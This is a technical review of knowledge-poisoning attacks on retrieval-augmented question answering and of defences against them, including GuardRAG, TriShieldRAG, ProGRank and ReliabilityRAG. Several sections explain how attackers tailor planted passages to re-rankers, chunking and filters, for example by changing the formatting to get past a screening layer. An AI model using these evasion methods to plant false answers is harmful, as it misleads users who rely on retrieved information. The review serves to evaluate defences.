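For GuardRAG, honest agreement looks like an attack. Jiao and colleagues tested it on three kinds of clean pool:

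| Clean pool | Accuracy | Clean passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90.0% | 11.4% |
| With near-identical copies of correct passages | 90.0% | 27.2% |
| With paraphrases of correct passages | 72.0% | 35.6% |

The copies did no harm because most of the passages removed were duplicates. The paraphrases were different enough to survive that step but similar enough to form groups, and accuracy fell by 18 points. Even in the unmodified pools, GuardRAG removed a larger share of clean passages than in any of the attack tests. During an attack, the group it removes is usually the planted one, so the removal rates measured under attack understate the harm in normal use.

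CoordGuard did more harm on clean pools. It removed passages from about 90% of them and lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 32.8% to 19.2%. In 80% of the cases where it made a clean answer worse, the removed group contained the only passages that supported the correct answer. A version that acts only on unusually high scores kept accuracy at 31.5%, but attacks succeeded 33.1% of the time. They succeeded 16.7% of the time against the version that always removes a group and 57.6% without a defence.

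RAGDefender's results on clean pools look much better, with a 2% loss in accuracy for Gemini and no measurable change for the other generators. But each clean pool for Natural Questions had one passage with the answer and several loosely related ones, so the test provides little evidence about pools in which honest passages agree.

Accuracy scores can also miss the harm done by removing genuine passages. Jiao and colleagues describe a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named the wrong county and four genuine ones named the right one, but all nine were similar enough to form a single group. GuardRAG removed them all and left only a page of apartment listings. The generator still gave the right county, presumably from its training, so the case counted as a success. Its training would be unlikely to cover a fact such as the warranty on one company's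 pump.

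## What happens when the attacker prepares for the re-ranker?

An attacker who knows that a system re-ranks its passages can tailor planted text to the re-ranker as well as the retriever. When Qian tested this against a small cross-encoder, the prepared attack regained 6.2 of the 11.4 points of hit rate that the re-ranker had removed. Nie and colleagues' prepared attack succeeded more than 88% of the time against chunking and re-ranking together, compared with 12% to 37% for earlier attacks. But Yin and colleagues, who designed ProGRank, report average success rates below 5% for attacks they prepared against it.

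The three teams used different defences, so some disagreement is natural. They also differed in what the attacker knew, what they compared the prepared attack with, and how much of it they disclosed.

### Why an unprepared attack proves little

Suppose $D$ is a defence, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks within an attacker's means, and $a_0$ is the one attack that researchers tested. Then

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(a, D) \;\ge\; \mathrm{ASR}(a_0, D)$$

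where ASR is the attack success rate. The test measures the right-hand side, but a defender needs to know the left. If the tested attack often succeeds, the defence is weak. If it rarely succeeds, the defence may be strong, or the researchers may have picked an attack that happens to suit it.

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with three layers. The first screens documents as they enter the collection, the second re-ranks retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, and the third compares the answers of three language models. In a test with the original PoisonedRAG passages and 2.68 million passages from Natural Questions, the defence cut attack success from 79% to 1%.

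The researchers then changed only the formatting of the planted documents. All 500 got past the first layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time. The new format weakened the attack itself, which succeeded only 56% of the time against a system with no defence. But the defended system did no better than the undefended one. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with the defence and 86% without it.

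The other two layers were meant to catch what the first one missed, but they failed together because both relied on the same retrieved passages. The three language models could agree almost completely (0.96 out of 1) while the attack succeeded nearly every time. Mohanty and colleagues had expected these layers to work as long as planted passages made up less than half of the context. They measured limits of 21%, 25% and 56% on three collections.

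Researchers in other areas of machine learning faced this problem years ago. Mohanty and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten proposed detectors of manipulated inputs.

### What the attacker may know

The table sets out four levels of knowledge about the re-ranker.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do before planting anything |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Write for the retriever and the generator only |
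| A similar public model | Test text on that model and hope the result carries over |
| The real re-ranker's scores | Submit text and see how highly it scores |
| The exact model | Test text on an identical copy, as often as needed |

The second and fourth levels are the most realistic, since many re-rankers are public. An attacker who correctly guesses which one a system uses has the exact model, and even a wrong guess may give them a similar one. Access to scores is less likely, since a question-answering system doesn't need to show them to users.

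But a system that lists its sources does reveal whether a passage reached the generator. Kumar and Sahaym tested an attacker with roughly this much feedback against their own scorer, which filters passages rather than re-ranking them. The attacker knew what the scorer checked for and could make up to 500 attempts per document, learning each time only whether the document had passed. The attacker eventually got 97.7% of the documents through.

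The attempts themselves may have added little, because the same scorer had already missed 94.8% of planted passages made by changing one fact in a genuine passage. Most of the attacker's success seems to have come from knowing which signs to avoid.

The attacker also has to predict the question. *Confundo* (2026), another attack paper, criticizes earlier work for unrealistically assuming that the attacker can do this and that the system stores planted text exactly as written. In Qian's main test, which had no re-ranker, the generator endorsed the attacker's answer for 57.5% of questions, but it kept doing so through three rewordings of the question for only 38.9%. Qian doesn't report the second figure for the prepared attack.

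### A matched attack on a small cross-encoder

Qian's prepared attack uses the cross-encoder's scores when revising each document. The attacker used the same family of cross-encoder as the defender, and Qian describes the two as matched, so the attacker had the highest level of knowledge or close to it. The table compares this attack with the unprepared version.

| System and attack | Hit rate at 10 | Attack success rate | Time per document |
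|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever only | 84.6% | 57.5% | 15 minutes |
| With re-ranker, unprepared | 73.2% | 46.8% | 15 minutes |
| With re-ranker, prepared | 79.4% | 51.2% | 42 minutes |
| With hybrid search and re-ranker, unprepared | 67.3% | 41.5% | 15 minutes |
| With hybrid search and re-ranker, prepared | 71.6% | 44.1% | 51 minutes |

Preparation recovered 54% of the lost hit rate at 10 but 41% of the lost attack success. One likely reason is that the generator receives only five passages, so a planted document that climbs back to rank 8 counts as a hit at 10 but doesn't affect the answer. Qian gives no hit rate at 5 for the prepared attack. In the unprepared tests, the attack success rate was about 76% of the hit rate at 5. If that ratio still held, the prepared attack's hit rate at 5 would be about 67%, compared with 62.4% for the unprepared attack and 76.8% without a re-ranker.

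Hybrid search held up better because it is harder to write a document that scores well with three different scorers. The attacker prepared for the keyword scores too, but recovered only a quarter of the lost hit rate and a sixth of the lost attack success.

Preparing for the re-ranker raises the time per document from 15 minutes to 42. That would hardly matter to someone who wants one wrong answer about one pump's warranty, but someone attacking every question in the test would need about 100 days instead of 36 to prepare all 3,452 documents one after another.

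Qian also limited the attack by requiring the text to stay fluent. In a test without a re-ranker, loosening that requirement raised the hit rate at 10 from 84.6% to 87.9%. The figures in the table therefore don't show the most that an attacker with the same knowledge could achieve.

### An attack that loses almost nothing to the pipeline

Nie and colleagues designed their attack to produce text that scores well with both the retriever and the re-ranker and still makes sense after the software splits it into chunks. In their main setting, the attacker has public models similar to the defender's, but not the defender's own models or chunk settings.

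The attack succeeded between 88.8% and 95.9% of the time across six generators and three datasets. With GPT-4o, the whole pipeline lowered the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point on each dataset, compared with passing the retriever's results straight to the generator.

Lenient scoring can't explain this result. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's output matched the attacker's answer for 92.2% of questions and contained the correct answer for 13.6%. Even if every output with the correct answer also matched the attacker's, 78.6% of outputs would still have given the attacker's answer without the correct one.

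Chunking reduced success more than re-ranking did. With chunks of 128 characters, the attack succeeded 80% to 86% of the time, and 70% to 78% when the system processed each document as a whole before splitting it. The attack also succeeded 65% to 86% of the time against four defences the attacker had not prepared for, including TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, which both compare passages.

For a given chunk size and chunking method, though, the results are strangely uniform, varying by only a few points across retrievers, re-rankers and generators. Other experiments found large differences between generators. In Jiao and colleagues' tests without a defence, for example, black-box PoisonedRAG was far more successful with Llama 2 than with GPT-4o.

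#### Which part of the attack matters most

Nie and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of why the attack works. In the text, they call tuning to the re-ranker the most important component, but in their table, removing coherence within each chunk weakened the attack more than removing that tuning did.

| Component removed | Success rate, from the table | Drop, from the table | Drop, from the text |
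|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | – | – |
| Tuning to the re-ranker | 55.8% | 36 points | 36 points |
| Coherence within each chunk | 43.4% | 49 points | 19 points |
| Robustness to where the cuts fall | 61.3% | 31 points | 11 points |

A second table varies how much weight the attack gives to the re-ranker. According to its note, the success rate is at least 91.5% across a range of settings, but the table shows 71.6% at the lower end of that range. At an even lower weight, success with GPT-4o was 45.3%, lower than the 55.8% when the attack ignored the re-ranker. This is possible, but Nie and colleagues don't explain it.

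The success rate is high however these points are resolved. But it is unclear how much of the success comes from preparing for the re-ranker and how much from writing passages that survive chunking, so a defender can't tell which part of the pipeline to strengthen.

### ProGRank under its designers' own attack

Yin and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG, LIAR-RAG and Joint-GCG to evade ProGRank. On average, the attacker's answer appeared without the correct one in 3.0% of outputs on HotpotQA, 1.6% on Natural Questions and 4.9% on MS MARCO. The language-model judge classified 1.6%, 3.4% and 1.9% of outputs, respectively, as supporting the attacker's answer. These judged rates were all zero before the attacks were adapted.

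The paper describes these attacks only as based on ProGRank. Neither the paper nor its supplement explains how the attacks tried to evade ProGRank, what the attacker knew or how many attempts the attacker made. Neither reports how often the prepared passages succeeded with no defence in place. That baseline matters because changes that make a passage's score more stable might also stop it from being retrieved or from influencing the generator's answer, and success would then be low even if ProGRank did nothing.

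Some of the figures can't be right. The average over the three attacks on MS MARCO is given as 4.9%, but the individual rates are 2.8%, 1.7% and 2.7%. The judged average for Natural Questions, 3.4%, is also higher than all three of the rates it averages. The errors are small, and no individual rate in the table is above 6%, so they don't change the overall result, but they make precise comparisons less reliable.

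An attacker can also prepare for ProGRank without access to it, by writing a clear page about the warranty that contains no optimised tokens. Yin and colleagues don't say whether their prepared versions dropped the optimised tokens of the original attacks.

### Why the results differ

The next table compares attack success rates against the same defence before and after the attacker prepares for it. For Nie and colleagues, the "before" figure comes from their own attack without tuning to the re-ranker. The ProGRank figures are the judged rates.

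| Defence | Who prepared the attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cross-encoder | Designer of the attack | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Chunking and re-ranking | Designers of the attack | 55.8% | 92.2% |
| TriShieldRAG | Designers of the defence | 1% | 62% |
| ProGRank | Designers of the defence | 0% | 1.6% to 3.4% |

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Nie and colleagues mainly compare their attack with older ones, most of which did badly once the system chunked and re-ranked documents. Their attack scores 79 points higher than PoisonedRAG's 13.3% on Natural Questions, and 36 points higher than its own version without tuning to the re-ranker. Qian's baseline was already a strong attack that had lost only 10.7 points to the re-ranker, so tuning could have gained at most 10.7 points by recovering that loss.

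The remaining difference between 36 points and 4 is harder to explain. Qian's attacker probably had the closer match to the defender's model but gained less. The fluency requirement may have weakened that attack, and Qian used a stricter judge. The starting text may also matter. Nie and colleagues began with passages written to answer the question, which re-rankers rank higher, while Qian added the false claim to an existing passage on the topic.

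People who design a defence have less reason to try hard to break it. Yet Mohanty and colleagues broke their own defence, and Kumar and Sahaym broke their own scorer. Both teams explain what their attacker did, so others can judge whether the attempt was serious, which they can't do for ProGRank.

Computing time is a poor measure of how hard an attacker tried. A formatting change took TriShieldRAG from 1% to 62%, while nearly half an hour of extra optimisation per document gained Qian's attacker 4.4 points. A filter that depends on a telltale sign fails when the attacker removes the sign. With a relevance scorer, the attacker has nothing so simple to remove, because the planted page has to outscore honest pages. But as earlier sections explained, a page that clearly states a false answer may do that without any preparation.

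*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* supports the more worrying results. Its attack makes very small changes to a readable document to help it through re-ranking, and it outperformed existing attacks across several datasets, language models and re-rankers. One planted document could be enough. Qian's prepared attack also used one document per question, so an attacker doesn't need to plant many documents to get past a re-ranker.

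### Does text prepared for one re-ranker work on another?

If documents prepared against one re-ranker don't work against others, a defender could gain some protection by using an unusual re-ranker or keeping the choice secret. Researchers can test this directly by preparing documents against each of several re-rankers and running every set through all of them. With three re-rankers, this gives nine results. Three show what an attacker with the exact model can do, and the other six show what happens when the attacker guesses wrong.

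None of these papers publishes such a table. Nie and colleagues write that attacks transfer strongly between re-rankers of the same type, but the table they cite compares versions of their attack and contains no results on transfer. They report similar success rates against MonoT5 and a BGE re-ranker, which would be good evidence of transfer if the attacker had prepared for only one of them, but they don't say which model the attacker used in each test. The same question applies to the several re-rankers in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*.

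Qian measured transfer between retrievers but not between re-rankers, and left attacks prepared for the two larger re-rankers to future work. Running the documents already prepared for the 22-million-parameter model through the other two would have been an easy first test.

Even if documents prepared for one re-ranker fail against another, the second may still be vulnerable to documents prepared for it. Kumar and Sahaym tested documents prepared for their own scorer against other defences and treat the results as lower bounds on attack success, because an attacker who prepared for each defence could do better. Keeping the model secret therefore helps only until the attacker finds out or guesses which one it is.

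### What a convincing test of a probe would require

A prepared attacker may be able to evade a probe on the re-ranker's activations without making the planted page look less relevant, because the probe relies on signals that the relevance score leaves out. However, the attacker can change only the page's words, and each change affects many activation entries at once. Text that evades the probe and still looks relevant may therefore be hard to find, and only an experiment can show how hard.

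The attacker in that experiment should have the re-ranker and, in the most demanding version, the trained probe. A slightly weaker attacker who trains their own practice probe is also realistic, since anyone can download a public re-ranker and run planted and clean passages through it. If a defence fails against this weaker attacker, keeping its probe secret helps little.

An attacker must do more than evade the probe to succeed. Kumar and Sahaym count an edited document as a success only if the system still retrieves it, its false claim is intact and it passes the filter. For a re-ranker, the document must also stay above the cutoff, and the generator must give the attacker's answer. If 90% of retrieved documents evaded the probe, 60% of those stayed in the top five and the generator followed 75% of the ones that stayed, the attack would succeed about 40% of the time. Reporting only the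 90% would make the probe look much worse than it is.

The researchers should fix the probe's threshold on clean contexts before the attack begins and report its false positive rate. They should run the prepared text against an undefended system to check that it still works, and increase the attacker's effort until the success rate stops rising. The attacks should include a single fluent passage with one changed fact, since a failed search for optimised tokens might only mean that the search got stuck. If the defender then retrains the probe on the successful passages, the attacker should get another chance to adapt.

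No one appears to have published a test of an attacker who prepares for CEG-RAG, the re-ranker probe by Moradi and colleagues, or for any similar defence. Mohanty and colleagues criticise RevPRAG, which reads the generator's activations, for lacking such a test. The nearest result is the 97.7% evasion rate against Kumar and Sahaym's scorer, but that scorer uses features of the text and its embedding, and a probe on a cross-encoder's activations might be harder to evade.

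## What do these defences cost, and how ready are they for use?

An ordinary re-ranker adds a fraction of a second per question and often improves answers when there is no attack. Most specialised defences take longer, with published times ranging from under a second to about two minutes per question, and some also answer fewer questions correctly when there is no attack. Several have public code, but researchers have mostly tested them on small collections.

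### Delay

Qian timed ordinary re-rankers, and Yin and colleagues timed ProGRank and three other defences. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a defence that looks for contradictions between passages.

| Defence | Seconds per question | What the figure covers | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, 22 million parameters | 0.12 | Added delay | Qian |
| Cross-encoder, 33 million parameters | 0.18 | Added delay | Qian |
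| MonoT5-base, 220 million parameters | 0.34 | Added delay | Qian |
| ReliabilityRAG, 10 passages | 0.61 | Total (0.17 without it) | Shen and colleagues |
| ReliabilityRAG, 50 passages | 1.32 | Total (0.25 without it) | Shen and colleagues |
| GRADA | 0.90 | Total | Yin and colleagues |
| ProGRank | 4.73 | Total | Yin and colleagues |
| GMTP | 14.60 | Total | Yin and colleagues |
| RAGuard | 118.17 | Total | Yin and colleagues |

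The three papers can be compared only roughly, because their hardware and pool sizes differ. Yin and colleagues also give no time for an undefended system. But GRADA took 0.90 seconds in total, so the steps shared by all four systems they timed can't take longer than that. ProGRank must therefore add at least 3.8 seconds, GMTP 13.7 and RAGuard 117.

These differences come mostly from how often each method runs a model. GRADA only compares passages with each other, while ProGRank needs about 1,100 retriever runs per question (20 for each of about 55 candidates). GMTP makes up to ten BERT predictions per passage, and RAGuard reruns the generator once for each passage it leaves out.

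Hardware can matter just as much. Kumar and Sahaym's version of the ReliabilityRAG contradiction check took 7.3 seconds per question on a desktop processor. The original took 0.03 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, although longer texts may explain part of the gap. On the same desktop processor, the first stage of TrustRAG took 0.13 seconds and RAGDefender took 0.02.

Yin and colleagues suggest speeding up ProGRank by testing only the highest-scoring candidates. Testing the top eight of 55 would cut the work by about 85%. But if five of those eight were planted, only three clean passages would be available to promote, so a five-passage context would include at least two planted ones.

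### Correct answers lost when nobody is attacking

Yin and colleagues also ran the four defences on passages with no planted content. They measured word overlap with the correct answer on HotpotQA (F1) and MS MARCO (ROUGE-L), and exact matches on Natural Questions. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | No defence | GRADA | GMTP | RAGuard | ProGRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.440 | 0.251 | 0.300 | 0.431 | 0.304 |
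| Natural Questions | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| MS MARCO | 0.235 | 0.251 | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.202 |

The clearest losses are on HotpotQA, whose questions require two facts. ProGRank lost 31% of the undefended score there, and GRADA lost 43%. GRADA also had a large loss on this dataset in its designers' own tests. RAGuard hardly changed the scores on any dataset, but it was by far the slowest of the four and stopped the fewest attacks.

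The differences on Natural Questions are probably too small to mean anything. The undefended system's reported score of 0.175 ± 0.035 is what two runs scoring 0.15 and 0.20 would produce. ProGRank's 0.225 ± 0.106 fits runs of 0.15 and 0.30, and the other three results also fit pairs of runs scoring multiples of 0.05. Scores would be multiples of 0.05 if each run had 20 questions. In that case, ProGRank answered nine of 40 questions correctly, and the undefended system answered seven.

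Whether a loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a defence lowers the attack success rate by $s$ and clean accuracy by $c$, and one answer chosen by an attacker does as much harm as $w$ lost correct answers. The defence does more good than harm when the share of questions under attack is above

$$p = \frac{c}{c + w s}$$

In the tests by Zheng and colleagues with GPT-3.5, the strongest version of GRADA lowered attack success on HotpotQA by 49 points and clean accuracy by 14.3. If giving the attacker's answer is as bad as getting a clean question wrong, GRADA is worthwhile only when attackers target more than 23% of questions. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 2.8%. On MS MARCO, GRADA lowered attack success by 38 points and clean accuracy by only 0.7, so it would be worthwhile above 1.8% even if the two errors are equally bad.

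Kumar and Sahaym apply the same reasoning to single passages. If letting a planted passage through is $\rho$ times as harmful as removing a clean one, a filter should remove any passage whose estimated probability of being planted is at least $1/(1+\rho)$. This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful and about 9% when $\rho$ is 10. None of the defences they surveyed sets its threshold by the harm of each error. The rule also requires accurate probabilities, and those from their own scorer became badly wrong when they changed the length of the planted text.

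### Adding a vote over separate answers

A system can also limit the influence of a planted passage after re-ranking. Qian had the generator answer the question once from each passage, grouped answers with similar meanings, and returned the answer from the largest group. The table shows the results for the unprepared attack on Natural Questions, with one planted document per question.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Delay |
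|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1× |
| Hybrid search and re-ranker | 41.5% | 0.12 seconds more |
| Vote over 5 passages | 38.2% | 5× |
| Vote over 10 passages | 31.4% | 10× |
| Hybrid search, re-ranker and vote over 5 | 25.6% | 6× |
| Hybrid search, re-ranker and vote over 10 | 21.3% | 11× |

The layers worked well together. Hybrid search and re-ranking cut attack success to 72% of its original level, and voting over five passages cut it to 66%. If the two effects were independent, combining them would give an attack success rate of 27.6%, close to the measured 25.6%. Voting over ten passages instead of five lowered the rate by only another 4.3 points and almost doubled the delay. An attacker who prepares for all the layers may do better, since TriShieldRAG's layers failed together after a simple change of format.

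The planted document was among the top five passages for 76.8% of questions, and a vote among the five passages alone still gave the attacker's answer for 38.2%. One planted document can win the vote probably because most honest passages don't contain the answer. In a different collection of search results for Natural Questions, Shen and colleagues found the correct answer in only 31% of the retrieved passages. At that rate, a planted passage would compete with only one or two correct votes out of five.

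The delay could be much shorter than the table suggests, because the generator can produce the separate answers at the same time. Shen and colleagues generated ten in 0.27 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds for one ordinary answer.

Qian doesn't report how the vote affects accuracy when nothing is planted, but Shen and colleagues measured this for RobustRAG, the earlier defence that inspired the vote. RobustRAG combines separate answers by their keywords or word probabilities. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the keyword version lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 66.6% to 60.4%. It hurt longer answers more, lowering the score for written biographies from 81.0 to 61.2 out of 100.

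Zhang and colleagues tested RobustRAG in their benchmark, RAG Security Bench (RSB). On Natural Questions, RobustRAG cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 62% to 31%. Another RSB attack, Phantom, got no planted text retrieved on that dataset, so its results effectively show accuracy on clean passages. That accuracy was 99% without a defence, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. But TrustRAG stopped more attacks than RobustRAG and cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 5%.

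### Rank as a sign of trust

ReliabilityRAG also has the generator answer from each passage separately, but it uses these answers to choose passages. It drops any passage that doesn't help the generator answer the question. A second model, trained to detect contradictions, then compares every pair of answers. ReliabilityRAG finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives only that set to the generator. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.

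Suppose the manual's page ranks first and gives the warranty as two years, a planted page ranks second and gives five, and a dealer's page ranks third and also gives two years. The manual's and dealer's pages form the largest consistent set, so the defence discards the planted page. Without the dealer's page, there would be two sets of one passage each, and the defence would keep the higher-ranked one. That is the manual's page in this order, but it would be the planted page if that ranked first.

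This method compares the claims in the passages, which GRADA and GuardRAG don't do. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini when one of ten passages contains a false account.

| Dataset and defence | Nothing planted | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no defence | 77.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| RealtimeQA, RobustRAG | 71.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76.0% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
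| Natural Questions, no defence | 66.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 60.4% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

ReliabilityRAG lowered clean accuracy by at most one point here and prevented most of the damage. Shen and colleagues argue for trusting rank because search engines have spent decades fighting attempts to manipulate their results. That argument is much weaker for a relevance re-ranker, which often ranks a clear false answer highly. In their experiments, they reordered Google's results with a relevance re-ranker and then put the planted passage at a chosen rank. The experiments therefore measure how much harm a planted passage does at each rank, but not how hard it is for an attacker to get it there.

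#### What the guarantee assumes

Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a planted passage surviving falls exponentially as the number of passages grows. The proof holds for planted passages at any rank, provided they make up at most a fifth of the total. If the contradiction detector made no mistakes, the method would work whenever fewer than half the passages were planted.

With ten passages, two of them planted, the proof holds only if the detector reports false contradictions in fewer than 6.25% of honest pairs. The detector is wrong on about 9% of pairs in a standard test, but that figure includes all types of error, so it may or may not meet this condition. The proof also assumes that errors are independent. But if three honest pages all give the answer "two years", the detector compares the same two answers each time and will probably repeat any mistake.

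Kumar and Sahaym tested the method well outside these limits. On Natural Questions, with five passages planted by PoisonedRAG among ten candidates, their version missed 93.5% of the planted passages and removed 45.8% of the clean ones. This doesn't contradict the proof, because five passages that agree on a false answer can easily form the largest consistent set.

For larger pools, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 samples of two passages each, has the generator answer from each sample, and looks for contradictions between the answers. Higher-ranked passages are more likely to be drawn, so the guarantee depends directly on rank. With 50 passages and the paper's settings, one planted passage at the top is a bigger threat than 20 at the bottom, because the top passage has about 10% of the total weight and the bottom 20 together have less than 4%.

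In the paper's example, planted passages have 10% of the weight and the failure rate is at most 2.1%. This bound assumes that the method still works when nearly half of the samples contain planted text, which the paper proves only for a perfect detector. For an imperfect detector, the limit is one fifth of the samples, and the same formula gives a bound of 99.6%. The proof therefore guarantees almost nothing in that case, although the method may still work.

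In experiments with Mistral on RealtimeQA, a planted passage containing an instruction stayed in the selected set for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked 50th. RobustRAG had a lower attack success rate than ReliabilityRAG when the planted passage ranked first. A company that puts this version of ReliabilityRAG behind a relevance re-ranker would rely on the re-ranker to keep planted text away from the top.

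### Code, independent tests and scale

Several of these methods have passed peer review. GRADA appeared at EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language processing, and GMTP appeared in the *Findings* of ACL 2025, another major conference in the field. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *ReliabilityRAG* in 2025, and one of its workshops accepted RAGuard.

The table shows which defences have public code and which ones a different team has tested.

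| Defence | Code | Tested by a different team |
|---|---|---|
| GRADA | Public | Yin and colleagues; Li, Guo and Xu |
| GMTP | Public | Yin and colleagues |
| RAGuard | Public | Yin and colleagues |
| TrustRAG | Public | Zhang and colleagues; Kumar and Sahaym |
| RAGDefender | Public | Kumar and Sahaym |
| ReliabilityRAG | Promised on acceptance | Kumar and Sahaym, with their own version |

Kumar and Sahaym found no code repository for FilterRAG or RevPRAG. The results for ProGRank, GuardRAG and CEG-RAG in earlier sections all come from the teams that designed them.

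Independent tests show that GRADA's results depend heavily on the candidate pool. GRADA did poorly in its designers' test when five of ten candidates were planted. Yin and colleagues also planted five PoisonedRAG passages per question, but among 50 clean ones, and GRADA kept the attack's success rate to 10% or less. A larger pool may therefore strengthen GRADA without adding much time, since it was the fastest of the four methods in that comparison.

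Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on PoisonedRAG's original passages. With five planted and five clean passages, it removed 99.6% of the planted ones and 12.2% of the clean ones. When they gave it only the retriever's top five passages, all five were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned an empty context for 84. An empty context stops the attack but leaves the generator with no passages to work from, so a real system would need to fetch more or decline to answer.

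None of the seven defences in RSB is a re-ranker, although its 13 attacks and 15 datasets would make it a natural place to compare re-rankers. Its standard set-up passes the retriever's top five passages straight to the generator. Nie and colleagues call for more realistic security tests.

Few of these defences have been tested on a full-size collection. Yin and colleagues tested ProGRank with 50 clean passages per question and left large-scale search to future work. Kumar and Sahaym used collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents. TriShieldRAG is an exception, having been tested on 2.68 million passages.

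Qian recommends a re-ranker as one layer of defence, based on tests with 361,000 passages. Without any defence, the same attack's success rate fell from 57.5% on that collection to 41.5% on one with 21 million passages, where planted documents had more competition. Hybrid search and re-ranking also lowered it to 41.5% on the smaller collection. Qian didn't test the defences on the larger collection, so how much they would add there is unknown.
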